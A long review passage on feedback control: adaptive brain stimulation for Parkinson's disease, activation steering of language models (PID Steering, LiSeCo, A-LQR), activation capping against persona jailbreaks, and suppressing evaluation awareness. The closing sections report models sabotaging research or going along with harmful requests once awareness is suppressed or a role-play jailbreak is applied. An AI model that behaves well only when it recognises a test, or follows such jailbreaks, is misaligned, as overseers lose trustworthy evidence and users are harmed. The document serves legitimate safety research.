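ADAPT-PD is therefore good evidence that most patients who tolerate adaptive stimulation do about as well on it as before, but only weak evidence that they do better. Encouragingly, 44 of the 45 patients who completed the test period chose to stay on an adaptive mode. But Koeglsperger and colleagues note that patients were almost as likely to choose a mode that had given them less good time as one that had given them more. The patients may have valued something the diary didn't record, such as steadier symptoms.

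Measuring brain activity also uses power, which reduced the energy saving. In the median patient, battery life improved by 5% a year in dual-threshold mode and worsened by 4% in single-threshold mode.

### Side effects and approval

The FDA's safety figures cover 85 people, including 17 in a second group whose electrodes could aim the current. Stimulation-related problems were most common during adjustment, when 39 of 70 patients had at least one. The share fell to 17 of 60 during the test period and stayed near 28% afterwards. In the main group, the manufacturer, Medtronic, counted such problems in 8 of 35 patients in single-threshold mode and 5 of 40 in dual-threshold mode, none of them serious. One patient later had a serious fall and a spinal fracture that may have been related to the device.

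Only 4 of the 85 patients had a stimulation-related problem in the opening period on continuous stimulation. That period was short, the patients' settings were already stable, and the researchers counted any complaint that required reprogramming, so the difference doesn't show that adaptive stimulation is more dangerous. But the trial also can't show that the two are equally safe, because no group stayed on continuous stimulation for the same length of time.

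Medtronic has sold the adaptive feature in Japan since May 2020 and in Europe since January 2025. The FDA approved it for Parkinson's disease on 20 February 2025. The implants already contained the software, but it was switched off, so doctors can turn it on without another operation.

### Blinded comparisons

*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (Oehrn, Cernera and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller trial with a better comparison, in four men with troublesome swings in their symptoms. For a month, each man received adaptive stimulation and his best continuous settings in randomly ordered blocks of several days, without being told which was in use. According to NIH's *Personalized deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2024), adaptive stimulation significantly reduced the time the men spent with their most bothersome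 symptom, improved their quality of life and had no unwanted side effects. Physics World's *Adaptive deep brain stimulation reduces Parkinson's disease symptoms* puts the reduction at 50%.

Blinding makes it much less likely that expectation explains the improvement, but four men are too few to show how often other patients would benefit. Oehrn and colleagues searched each man's recordings for the best marker of his condition, and in all four they chose a *gamma* rhythm, which is faster than beta and synchronizes with the stimulation. This rhythm is strong when dopamine is high, so the device lowers the current when the signal rises, the opposite of the beta rule. The result supports adapting stimulation to the patient, but it provides little evidence about whether the beta rule in the approved device works better than a constant current.

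*Chronic adaptive versus conventional deep brain stimulation in Parkinson's disease*, another blinded pilot, found that adaptive and continuous stimulation improved patients about equally in the short term. Over a longer period, 80% of patients did better on adaptive stimulation, and 80% chose to continue with it.

*At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Cui, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed one man through four blinded weeks of dual-threshold adaptive stimulation on one side of his brain, then four of continuous stimulation. His symptom scores in the clinic were similar under both. In a daily finger-tapping test at home, he averaged 81 with adaptive stimulation and 76 with continuous. But he had adaptive stimulation first, so anything that made him worse over the two months would also have lowered his score with continuous stimulation.

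### When beta is a poor guide

A controller that responds to beta activity reduces it, but the patient benefits only if the symptoms also improve. In Cui's patient, daytime beta was higher on adaptive stimulation, probably because the average current was lower, yet his movement was no worse. A designer judging the two treatments by beta alone would have chosen the wrong one, or at least seen a difference that the patient did not notice.

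Some patients have no usable signal. Clinicians in ADAPT-PD found a strong enough peak in 85% of patients on medication and 92% off it, but these figures may be too high because some doctors had checked for a signal before enrolling people. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that beta explains only about 17% to 20% of the variation in the severity of movement symptoms across patients. This weak relationship matters less because the device compares each patient only with themselves at other times, but it does mean that a threshold that suits one patient can be useless for another.

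*Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (Busch, Kaplan and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail what goes wrong in ordinary use. Eight patients received dual-threshold stimulation and needed an average of 7.8 programming visits. At the first follow-up visit, the current was stuck at one of its limits in 6 of the 16 brain hemispheres. In three hemispheres, beta drifted over several days until the original thresholds no longer worked. One patient's thresholds, set from a short recording in the clinic, were too high for use at home, so the current stayed at its minimum while symptoms continued.

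Movement causes a more dangerous error. Walking or dyskinesia can disturb the recording in a way that looks like high beta. The device then raises the current, which can worsen the dyskinesia and disturb the recording further. This turns negative feedback into positive feedback, and only the upper limit on the current stops it. In one patient, Busch and colleagues confirmed that walking raised the current this way. They switched to the signal from the less affected side of the brain, lowered the upper limit, and made the device wait 3.6 seconds before responding.

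Heartbeats can also contaminate the signal. In a patient with two separate implants, one could pick up the other's stimulation and respond to it instead of to brain activity, so under the FDA's labelling, doctors should not use the adaptive mode in such patients.

Despite these problems, Busch's patients rated their overall well-being higher on adaptive stimulation (6.7 versus 5.9), and six of the eight stayed on it. The patients knew which treatment they were getting, so the ratings have the same weakness as ADAPT-PD's diaries.

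### Symptoms that need another signal

Beta activity tracks slowness and stiffness best. It is a poor marker of tremor, and its relationship with mood, thinking and sleep is weak or inconsistent. Tremor did not get worse in Busch's patients, possibly because the clinician had set the lower limit on current high enough to control it.

Walking is harder to treat with adaptive stimulation because the legs alternate within about a second, while dual-threshold mode takes minutes to respond. In *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson's disease* (2026), Louie, Balakid and colleagues tried matching stimulation to each step. They implanted electrodes in the internal globus pallidus and on the surface of the brain in five patients, then searched the recordings from each hemisphere for a signal that marked the swing of the leg on the opposite side. The best signal differed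 between patients and between the two hemispheres of one patient's brain. In one hemisphere it lay at 42 to 44 cycles per second, well above the beta band.

The device raised the current from half to full strength during each swing. In the clinic, the patients' steps became more symmetrical. Three patients then tried continuous stimulation and two versions of the adaptive method at home, for 8 to 10 days each, in a double-blind comparison. They fell less often with adaptive stimulation, and their other symptoms stayed under control. This is promising for a symptom that continuous stimulation often treats badly, but falls are irregular, and three people have few of them in a few weeks.

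Fleeting and colleagues describe a slower alternative, in which the device uses brain activity to tell whether a patient is sitting, standing or walking and applies a different setting for walking. This improved walking and other movement symptoms in three people. The controller is still simple in both methods, and the researchers improved it by choosing a signal more closely related to the problem they wanted to solve.

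### Benefit over the years

Most evidence of lasting benefit comes from continuous stimulation. *10-year clinical outcomes of subthalamic nucleus versus pallidal deep brain stimulation* compared patients' movement symptoms with stimulation on and medication off to their symptoms before surgery. Two years after surgery, symptoms had improved by 35% in patients with electrodes in the subthalamic nucleus and 40% in those with electrodes in the globus pallidus. By seven years, the improvement was about 17% in both groups. At ten years it was 33% and 22%, respectively, but only 77 of the original 156 patients still had data, and they may have been healthier than the rest. Tremor improved most, while the early gains in slowness, posture and walking shrank.

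Quality of life follows a similar course at first. *Long term improvement in quality of life in Parkinson's disease* (Au, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) followed 387 patients and measured their quality of life on a scale where lower scores are better. The average score fell from 35 before surgery to 24 after one year, then rose to 30 by the third year.

Parkinson's disease gets worse with time, so these figures don't show that the stimulation stopped working. Patients would probably have declined further without it. The brain might also adjust to the stimulation, much as some artificial networks recover from interference, but a falling score isn't enough to distinguish this from the disease getting worse.

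Adaptive stimulation has a much shorter track record. Quality of life in ADAPT-PD changed little over about a year, and the trial had no continuous stimulation group for comparison. Koeglsperger and colleagues report that beta activity is usually stable for months to years once the brain has recovered from surgery, but clinicians still have to review the thresholds as medication and the disease change. If a patient's beta activity rises until the current reaches its upper limit and stays there, the device delivers a constant current, as in continuous stimulation, until a clinician changes the settings.

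## Language-model steering written as feedback control

The implants for Parkinson's disease keep one measurement near a setpoint over minutes or hours. Researchers have written similar controllers for language models, but these treat each layer as a time step, so a run lasts only a few dozen steps. The controller corrects an error at a higher layer than the one where it measured the error. The run ends after the last layer, when the model picks a token, and a new run begins for the next token.

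### Steering vectors as a proportional controller

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* treats the usual difference-in-means steering vector as an error signal. At each layer, the setpoint is the average activation for prompts that show the wanted behaviour, and the steering vector is the difference between that average and the average for the other prompts. Adding a multiple of the vector is *proportional* control, in which the correction is a fixed multiple of the present error. The same analysis covers activation addition, ablation and Mean-AcT, which computes its vectors one layer at a time from the error that remains after steering at earlier layers.

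If $e(k)$ is the average error at layer $k$ and $u(k)$ is the push, the error at the next layer is approximately

$$e(k+1) = A(k)\,e(k) - A(k)\,u(k) + w(k).$$

$A(k)$ is the layer's average *Jacobian*, the matrix of how much each output number changes per small change in each input number. Using this average leaves an error, the disturbance $w(k)$, because prompts differ and layers are not linear.

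Suppose the error is a single number and follows

$$e(k+1) = 0.9\,e(k) - 0.4\,e(k) + 0.5.$$

The layer by itself would keep 0.9 times the incoming error, the controller's push removes 0.4 times that error, and the disturbance adds a fixed 0.5. Without the push, the error settles at 5.0, the solution of $e = 0.9e + 0.5$, and with the push it settles at 1.0. The error never settles at zero because a proportional controller pushes only when there is an error. If the error reached zero, the push would stop and the disturbance would bring the error back to 0.5 at the next layer.

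A higher gain reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Even if the push removed the full 0.9, the error would settle at 0.5, and still higher gains would make it swing from one side of the target to the other. The paper proves more generally that if the layers' effects and the disturbance settle to constant values, proportional steering leaves a lasting error unless the disturbance is zero.

### What an integral term adds

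PID Steering, the method the paper proposes, adds two terms to the proportional one:

$$u(k) = K_p\,e(k) + K_i \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} e(j) + K_d\,\bigl(e(k) - e(k-1)\bigr).$$

The *integral* term grows as long as errors of the same sign persist, so it can go on pushing when the present error is zero. In the example, let $s(k)$ be the sum of all earlier errors and let the controller also remove 0.1 times this sum:

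$$e(k+1) = 0.5\,e(k) - 0.1\,s(k) + 0.5.$$

The error can now settle at zero with the sum at 5, because $0.1 \times 5$ exactly cancels the disturbance. Starting from an error of 5, the controllers compare as follows.

| Layers passed | No control | Proportional | Proportional and integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 1.25 | −0.23 |
| 7 | 5.00 | 1.03 | −0.80 |
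| 14 | 5.00 | 1.00 | −0.09 |

The integral term removes the lasting error but first overshoots the target. When the error reaches zero, the sum of errors is almost 10, twice the required value, and it can shrink only while the error is negative. In a model with seven layers, the integral term would have helped very little, since the final error would be −0.80 with it and 1.03 without it.

With many dimensions, the integral term can cancel only the part of the disturbance that some push could have produced. If a layer is insensitive to some direction in its input and the disturbance appears in a direction the layer can't produce, no earlier push will remove it. The proof also requires gains small enough to keep the loop stable, and the cancellation is complete only if the disturbance stops changing. Each transformer layer has its own weights, so a constant disturbance is a strong assumption.

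The *derivative* term responds to how fast the error is changing and is meant to slow the approach and reduce overshoot. The paper's proof that it does so compares controllers with and without the term at a moment when they have the same error and accumulated sum, but the derivative term changes both before that point. In the example above, adding a derivative term with a weight of 0.2 slightly increases the worst overshoot, from 0.80 to 0.87. The experiment is more persuasive than the proof. In an untrained model with 150 layers, proportional steering left a lasting error, the integral term removed it after a large overshoot, and the derivative term made that overshoot much smaller. But most language models have far fewer layers, which gives a controller less room to settle.

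The tests on trained models used 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that often lead a model to write something toxic. A separate classifier judged the continuations. Without steering, 4.17% of the continuations from Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, were toxic. Mean-AcT reduced this to 1.12% with vectors computed separately for each layer and to 0.68% with vectors computed in sequence. Adding the integral and derivative terms reduced it to 0.51%. In Llama-3-8B, from Meta, the same steps took the rate from 5.80% to 1.78%, 1.21% and 0.72%. The reduction from adding the integral and derivative terms is about as large as the variation between runs, which was about 0.2 percentage points for Gemma and 0.4 to 0.5 for Llama. Much of the benefit came from accounting for the steering at earlier layers, which proportional steering can already do.

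### Feedback from averages or from the prompt at hand

Skifstad and colleagues object that PID Steering is in effect open loop. The method uses feedback only while computing its vectors, before anyone uses the model, and its error signals come from averages over a set of training prompts. Every later prompt gets the same vectors, whatever its activations are.

This objection is correct for any method that adds a fixed vector. In theory, the integral term therefore removes a lasting error only in the *average*, and any one prompt can stay far from the target. Ablation is partly an exception because it removes however much of a direction is present in the current activations.

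An earlier method, LiSeCo, does measure each prompt. Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, trained a *linear probe* at each layer, a simple classifier that estimates from the activations how likely the text is to be toxic. The designer sets a limit $p$ on that probability. If the estimate is below the limit, the controller does nothing. If it is above, the controller applies the smallest push that brings it back to the limit,

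$$\theta = \frac{\log(1/p - 1) - w^\top x}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

where $x$ is the current activation and $w^\top x$ is the probe's score, which is higher for harmless text. With a limit of 20%, the score has to be at least 1.39. An activation with a score of 0, which the probe reads as a 50% chance of toxicity, gets a push that raises the score by 1.39. One with a score of 2, or about 12%, gets none.

Cheng and colleagues first wrote the task as a full optimal control problem that minimizes the total size of the pushes across all layers. Solving it exactly is too hard because the layers are so nonlinear, and even an approximate solution would slow down every token. They therefore solve it separately at each layer with one short formula, which ignores how a push affects later layers. This method guarantees that the probe's estimate stays within the limit, but the text can still be toxic if the probe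 is wrong.

### A-LQR, step by step

Skifstad and colleagues' method, A-LQR, adapts the linear quadratic regulator to a transformer. They wanted to use both a measurement of the current prompt and a plan for the layers ahead.

It starts with a feature direction, which is again a difference in means, for example between harmless and toxic prompts. At layer $k$, this difference has length $\mu_k$, and $v_k$ is the difference scaled to length 1. The strength of the feature in an activation $z_k$ is the projection $v_k^\top z_k$.

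The setpoint for that strength is $\beta_k^* = \lambda\mu_k$. The user picks the single number $\lambda$. Multiplying it by $\mu_k$ adapts the setpoint to each layer, because activations are much larger at some layers than at others. If $\mu_k$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 1.5, the setpoint is 6, and a prompt with a measured strength of 2 has an error of 4.

The team then computes one Jacobian matrix $A_k$ for each layer, at the average activation of the prompts with the wanted property. Together the matrices form a linear system that changes from layer to layer, like a model of a rocket's motion linearised along its planned flight path.

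The gains come from a calculation called the *Riccati recursion*, which runs backwards from the last layer. It keeps track of a matrix $S_k$, the price of a deviation at layer $k$ if the controller does its best from there on. With inputs that can push in any direction, the recursion is

$$K_k = (S_{k+1} + R_k)^{-1} S_{k+1} A_k, \qquad S_k = Q_k + A_k^\top S_{k+1}(A_k - K_k).$$

$Q_k$ sets the penalty for being off target and $R_k$ the penalty for pushing. In the earlier one-unit example, the activity grew by a fifth at every step and both penalties had a weight of 1. If that system runs for a fixed number of steps and the final deviation also has a weight of 1, the last three gains are 0.79, 0.76 and 0.60. The first of these equals, to two decimals, the gain for a run that never ends. The gain falls near the end because the deviation has little time left to grow, so pushing helps less. The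 recursion suits a transformer better than the theory behind the integral term does, because it takes the number of layers as given and doesn't assume that the system settles.

While the model runs, the controller measures the feature's strength at each layer and applies

$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k^\top z_k)\,K_k v_k.$$

In the example, the push is 4 times $K_k v_k$. Because $K_k$ is a matrix, it can change the push's direction as well as its size, turning it toward directions that the following layers will carry forward. The gains are the same for every prompt, but the error is measured on the current prompt, so the loop is closed.

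### Whether one set of matrices fits every prompt

Nettasinghe and Joseph showed that a linear approximation made for a particular prompt predicts the effect of small pushes well, but not whether it would work for another prompt. A-LQR relies on reusing the approximation across prompts, because computing new Jacobians for each one would be far too slow.

Skifstad and colleagues tested this by computing 50 Jacobians at each layer of Gemma-2-2B, each from a different prompt. They scored every pair from 0 to 1 on how well the matrices' strongest directions line up. The score reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and was lower in the middle ones. For prompts about a single concept, the score in the middle layers was around 0.5. Three other models gave similar results.

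This supports reusing the gains in the early and late layers, but only weakly supports it in the middle layers. The score also covers only the few directions that each layer amplifies most, so two matrices could score 0.8 and still act differently on a feature that depends on a weaker direction.

The method includes a bound on how far the activations can stray from the planned path. The bound is the sum of the starting deviation and the linear approximation's error at each layer, each shrunk by the corrections that follow. For example, if the controller halves any deviation at each layer and the approximation is never off by more than 0.1, the deviation eventually stays below 0.2. In ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, the real deviation stayed within the bound. The bound became looser with hostile prompts or a mixture of Japanese text and code, but the tracking remained stable.

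The bound has two weaknesses. It depends on how sharply each layer curves, which the team estimated from sampled runs, so it may not hold for a prompt unlike the samples. It also applies to a controller that corrects the whole deviation from the planned path, whereas A-LQR as the team uses it responds only to error along the feature direction, so the rest of the activation can drift without triggering a correction.

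### Toxicity and its price

Skifstad and colleagues ran the toxicity test on several models, with five rounds of 1,000 prompts. They also built a simpler method, S-PID, for comparison. It applies an ordinary PID controller to the same measured error as A-LQR but uses no Jacobians. To check whether steering damaged the models, they measured *perplexity*, which is how poorly another language model predicts the text. Higher perplexity often means less fluent text. They also measured scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects.

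| Model | Method | Toxic outputs | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 4.16% | 8.95 | 54.5% |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.50% | 8.70 | 54.6% |
| | PID Steering | 0.86% | 8.20 | 54.0% |
| | S-PID | 0.80% | 11.68 | 53.2% |
| | A-LQR | 0.18% | 12.26 | 53.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.14% | 6.74 | 66.0% |
| | Mean-AcT | 0.72% | 7.92 | 66.1% |
| | PID Steering | 0.70% | 7.59 | 66.8% |
| | S-PID | 0.66% | 8.10 | 65.8% |
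| | A-LQR | 0.12% | 8.35 | 67.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | None | 3.26% | 8.30 | 79.4% |
| | Mean-AcT | 3.64% | 10.03 | 78.5% |
| | PID Steering | 3.52% | 8.99 | 78.5% |
| | S-PID | 0.60% | 8.17 | 78.6% |
| | A-LQR | 0.12% | 9.01 | 78.5% |

A-LQR left the fewest toxic outputs in all three models, but the benefit depended on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, Mean-AcT reduced toxic continuations from 42 per thousand to 5 without raising perplexity. A-LQR removed about three more, but raised perplexity by 37% over the unsteered model. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the methods that used precomputed averages did nothing useful, while both methods that measured the current activation worked. This is good evidence for using feedback, but weaker evidence for using Jacobians, since S-PID works without them.

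PID Steering also did no better than Mean-AcT on Gemma-2-2B in these tests, although it had done better in its own paper. The advantage of its extra terms may depend on careful tuning.

A-LQR did not work equally well on every model. In Qwen-2.5-3B, the toxic share fell from 3.40% to 0.12%, but perplexity rose from 8.96 to 22.35, and the team could not explain why it rose so much more than in other models of that size. In the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, perplexity hardly changed, but the toxic share fell by a smaller proportion, from 5.64% to 1.12%. The team tested this model less thoroughly because of limited computing power.

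A second comparison used only highly toxic prompts and varied the setpoint. At mild settings ($\lambda$ from 0.5 to 1.5), S-PID usually removed more toxicity than A-LQR. At $\lambda$ of 2 and above, S-PID's text became incoherent in most models, while A-LQR's mostly stayed coherent. Skifstad and colleagues conclude that planning ahead is worthwhile for extreme targets. This is plausible because A-LQR's cost function penalizes large pushes and S-PID has no such penalty.

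But the same $\lambda$ does not produce the same toxicity under both controllers, so it is fairer to compare settings with similar results. The team also measured variety, as the share of word pairs in the output that are unique. In Gemma-2-2B, S-PID at $\lambda = 1.5$ gave 0.4% toxicity and a variety of 0.58, slightly better on both counts than A-LQR at $\lambda = 2.5$, which gave 1.0% and 0.56. In Llama-3-8B, A-LQR was better on both counts, with 1.3% and 0.55 at $\lambda = 2.5$, against 2.7% and 0.54 for S-PID at $\lambda = 1$. So the better controller depends on the model, and the simple one is sometimes good enough.

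A-LQR also takes more computing. It slowed Llama-3-8B from about 47 tokens a second to 34, while activation addition caused no slowdown. S-PID was about as slow as A-LQR. A-LQR's stored gains for Llama-3-8B take up 2 gigabytes of memory, on top of 9.6 for the model.

### Truthfulness and what it costs in knowledge

The other test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two trained judge models rated whether each answer was true and whether it was informative. The score is the percentage of true answers multiplied by the percentage of informative ones, so a model cannot score well by giving noncommittal answers. The table includes ODESteer, a recent method that reacts to the current activations but does not plan through the layers.

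| Model | Method | Truthful and informative | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 48.6 | 51.9% |
| | ODESteer | 63.5 | 52.9% |
| | S-PID | 58.3 | 50.8% |
| | A-LQR | 67.8 | 48.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 46.2 | 64.7% |
| | ODESteer | 62.4 | 59.6% |
| | S-PID | 63.0 | 64.4% |
| | A-LQR | 63.6 | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | None | 53.2 | 78.8% |
| | ODESteer | 71.6 | 78.1% |
| | S-PID | 61.5 | 75.9% |
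| | A-LQR | 76.3 | 71.7% |

In Qwen-2.5-14B, A-LQR raised the truthfulness score by 23 points and lowered the MMLU score by 7, while ODESteer raised truthfulness by 18 and lowered MMLU by less than one. Most users would probably prefer ODESteer for this model, since avoiding popular myths but getting more chemistry and law questions wrong is a doubtful improvement. In Llama-3-8B, the three methods had nearly equal truthfulness scores, and only ODESteer damaged the MMLU score.

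The truthfulness gains may also be somewhat overstated, because the team built its truthfulness direction from the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which has the same questions as the version it used for testing. The direction could reflect only what true answers to these questions have in common. A test on a different set of misconceptions would settle this. The team did run such a test for toxicity, applying A-LQR to a second collection of comments, and toxicity fell by as much or more.

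### The loop that runs through the text

A language model has a second kind of time besides its layers, because each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next. A push therefore also affects later text. A-LQR's plan leaves this out because it covers only a single pass from the first layer to the last. The controller runs again for each new token and measures the new activations, so it does respond to what the model has written, but it can't predict that a push will make the text worse twenty words later. Skifstad and colleagues suggest treating token choice as a disturbance in a longer plan, but nobody has yet shown that this works on a real model.

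The omission probably matters most when steering is strong. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on seven behaviours relevant to alignment and found that steered text collapsed in two ways, with the model either repeating itself or stopping too soon. Collapse often began abruptly as conditions changed. How easily it happened depended on the behaviour and on whether the vector pushed toward or away from it, as well as on steering strength. A single limit on strength therefore won't be safe for every behaviour.

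In that study, steering only the early tokens reduced collapse and kept most of the intended effect. One likely reason is that the model continues in the style of the first words, so steering later tokens would add to a change that the text already sustains. A controller with a setpoint should in principle steer less as the measured strength rises, but only if the projection onto the feature direction reflects what is happening in the text. Repetition, for example, may not show up in that projection.

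The generated text can also counteract the steering, since some models correct themselves partway through a steered answer. Feedback over time is easier to see in robots. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts its changes to the model's activations as the robot moves.

### A guarantee about a number

The guarantees of these methods apply only to a number inside the model. PID Steering bounds an average error, LiSeCo bounds a probe's estimate, and A-LQR bounds a projection. Whether the model then behaves well depends on how closely that number tracks its behaviour, and control theory does not address that relationship. Doctors face the same problem with beta activity, which an implant can lower without helping the patient.

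The toxicity experiments show how loosely the setpoint can be related to the toxicity of the output. With $\lambda$ set to 1, A-LQR reduced the share of toxic continuations from 40% to 13.2% in Llama-3-8B and from 31% to 7.0% in Qwen-2.5-14B. The setpoint does not specify how toxic the text may be, so someone has to calibrate it for each model by looking at its outputs.

The measurement can also be wrong. A projection isolates a feature only if other features lie at right angles to it, and Skifstad and colleagues acknowledge that features are only approximately at right angles. Suppose a model stores formality in a direction that overlaps with the truthfulness direction by 0.3. A very formal prompt, with a formality of 10, then adds 3 to the measured truthfulness. If the setpoint is 6 and the real truthfulness is 3, the controller measures 6 and makes no correction, so the answer is no more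 truthful than before even though the measured tracking error is zero.

This problem matters more as controllers improve, because a more accurate controller keeps a bad measurement closer to its setpoint. The fall in MMLU scores may be a sign of the problem. If the direction represented only truthfulness, it is not obvious why pushing along it would lower a model's score on factual questions by seven points. Either the direction includes something else or the pushes were large enough to disturb unrelated computations, and the experiments don't show which. Measuring how much scores fall after equally large pushes in random directions would help to distinguish these explanations.

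## Activation capping as a safety measure in chat models

A-LQR pushes a model's activations toward a target whenever the measured feature is too strong or too weak. A safety measure can be simpler, correcting the activations only when one number falls below a limit. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) built such a limit for the character that a chat model plays.

A model first learns to continue text of every sort, and so to write in the voice of many characters. Later training teaches it to answer as a helpful and harmless AI assistant. Lu and colleagues asked how firmly models stay in that character, and whether changing their activations could keep them in it.

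### Finding the direction

The team studied three open models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. With help from another language model, they listed 275 roles, including *consultant*, *gamer*, *ghost* and *hive*. Each model answered 240 questions in every role, under five different instructions for playing it, for 1,200 answers per role. A separate model judged whether each answer was fully in character. The team then averaged the activations over the fully in-character answers to get one vector per role, and did the same for 1,200 answers that the model gave as itself.

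The *Assistant Axis* is another difference in means, calculated separately at each layer:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{default}} - \bar{h}_{\text{roles}}.$$

As a check, the team looked for the direction along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles such as *reviewer* and *analyst*, and the default assistant lay almost at the reviewer end. At the middle layer, this direction and the Assistant Axis had a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. This agreement is good evidence that the axis reflects a real division inside the models, although a different list of roles might have produced a different main direction.

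Part of the axis seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When the team added the axis to the activations of *base models*, which have had only the first stage of training, the models' text more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant.

### How far models drift

Lu and colleagues tested whether models leave this character on their own by having other language models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The projection of the model's activations onto the axis stayed within the assistant's usual range during coding and writing help. It fell much lower in therapy-like conversations and in discussions about the nature of AI.

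The user's latest message predicted the projection of the next answer fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.53 and 0.77) but hardly predicted the change from the previous answer ($R^2$ of 0.10). Drift therefore depends more on what the user has just written than on how far the model has already moved. In one conversation where Qwen was playing a broker who deals in inside information, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought the projection back to normal. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

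The axis measures whether the model is in its usual character, and other characters can be harmless, so a low projection doesn't always mean harm. The team opened conversations in many roles and followed each opening with harmful questions. The projection of the opening answer correlated with the rate of harmful answers afterwards (|r| = 0.39 to 0.52), accounting for 15% to 27% of the variation. *Angel* and *demon* lie about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

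### Computing the cap

*Activation capping* sets a minimum $\tau$ for the projection. At each chosen layer, and for every token, the program replaces the activations $h$ with

$$h - v \cdot \min(v^\top h - \tau,\; 0),$$

where $v$ now has length 1. Suppose the activations have only two dimensions, with $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, $h = (5, 5)$ and a minimum of 10. The projection is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$, which is 3 too low. The program adds $3v = (1.8, 2.4)$, so the activations become (6.8, 7.4) and the projection is exactly 10. At right angles to the axis, nothing changes. If the projection had been 12, the minimum in the formula would have been 0 and the activations would have stayed as they were.

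This is the same kind of rule as LiSeCo's, but it uses a projection instead of a probe's estimate. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so the team capped several neighbouring layers at once. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

To choose $\tau$, Lu and colleagues measured the projections of 912,000 answers, some from the default assistant and some from other characters. They tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as limits, and the 25th gave the best balance between preventing harm and preserving ability. It is also close to the average projection of the assistant's ordinary answers, so the limit is tighter than a normal range would be. If ordinary answers spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the limit and receive a small push.

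### Fewer harmful answers, similar test scores

The main test used 1,100 *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Each included an instruction to play a character who would go along with a harmful request. Without capping, 65.3% to 88.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama. The team did not report capping results for Gemma.

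The team checked for damage with four benchmarks, covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. Overall performance did not fall, and a few settings slightly raised some of the scores. This is a better result than A-LQR's on truthfulness, where one model lost some of its general knowledge. However, none of the benchmarks measures creative writing, so they would probably not show whether capping makes fiction duller. This gap matters because requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant.

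If the original jailbreak success rates fell by 60%, about 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks would still succeed. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to the same questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The team also chose the settings by their scores on these same tests, so results on new prompts may be somewhat worse.

The researchers replayed a few longer conversations with the cap on. In one, a user came to believe they were discovering a new theory of machine consciousness. Without the cap, Qwen encouraged the belief even after the user mentioned that their family was worried, but with the cap it answered more cautiously. In another, a simulated user in distress withdrew from other people. Llama endorsed the withdrawal without the cap, but with the cap it recognised the distress and suggested contact with others. These cases are encouraging, but they are a handful of chosen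 examples, and the user's messages didn't change in response to the new answers, as a real user's would have.

### A threshold on a stand-in

The cap, like the adaptive implants for Parkinson's disease, makes no correction while its measurement stays on the right side of a threshold. It can remove the whole error at once, which the implants do not do, because it changes the same number it measures. Adding $3v$ raises the projection by exactly 3, whereas an implant's current affects beta activity only indirectly. The size of the correction is therefore difficult to tune in the implants but needs no tuning in the cap.

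Activation capping and neural control methods both act on a proxy for the outcome people care about. A higher projection of the model's activations onto the capped direction usually goes with harmless answers, but the cap cannot detect a harmful answer that the model gives in its ordinary professional character.

Measuring the projection may be useful even without the cap. *Assistant Axis*, Anthropic's summary of the research, describes monitoring it to detect drift as it begins. A developer could then pass the conversation to a person or a different model instead of altering activations.

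### Suppressing signs that a model recognises a test

Anthropic has also used steering to check whether its safety tests accurately show how a model behaves. Many tests put the model in an invented situation and give it a chance to misbehave. If the model recognises the test, its good behaviour may not carry over to real use. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* adds that a model can act on this recognition without mentioning it, and then reading its answers won't reveal the problem.

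Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report for a 2025 model, describes an attempt to remove the model's recognition that it was being tested. The researchers took some steering vectors from pairs of contrasting descriptions, such as an AI undergoing a test and an AI talking with a user. They took others from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that splits activations into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They suppressed each direction while the model took the tests. The system card uses "misaligned" to mean seriously unethical, such as deleting evidence before an inspection.

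| Test | Answers that mentioned a test, before steering | Misaligned actions before steering | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented temptations (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

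On the first test, most of the vectors produced misaligned actions in 1% to 5% of cases or not at all. Suppressing ten random autoencoder directions by the same amount produced no misaligned actions. Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it had also improved in other ways.

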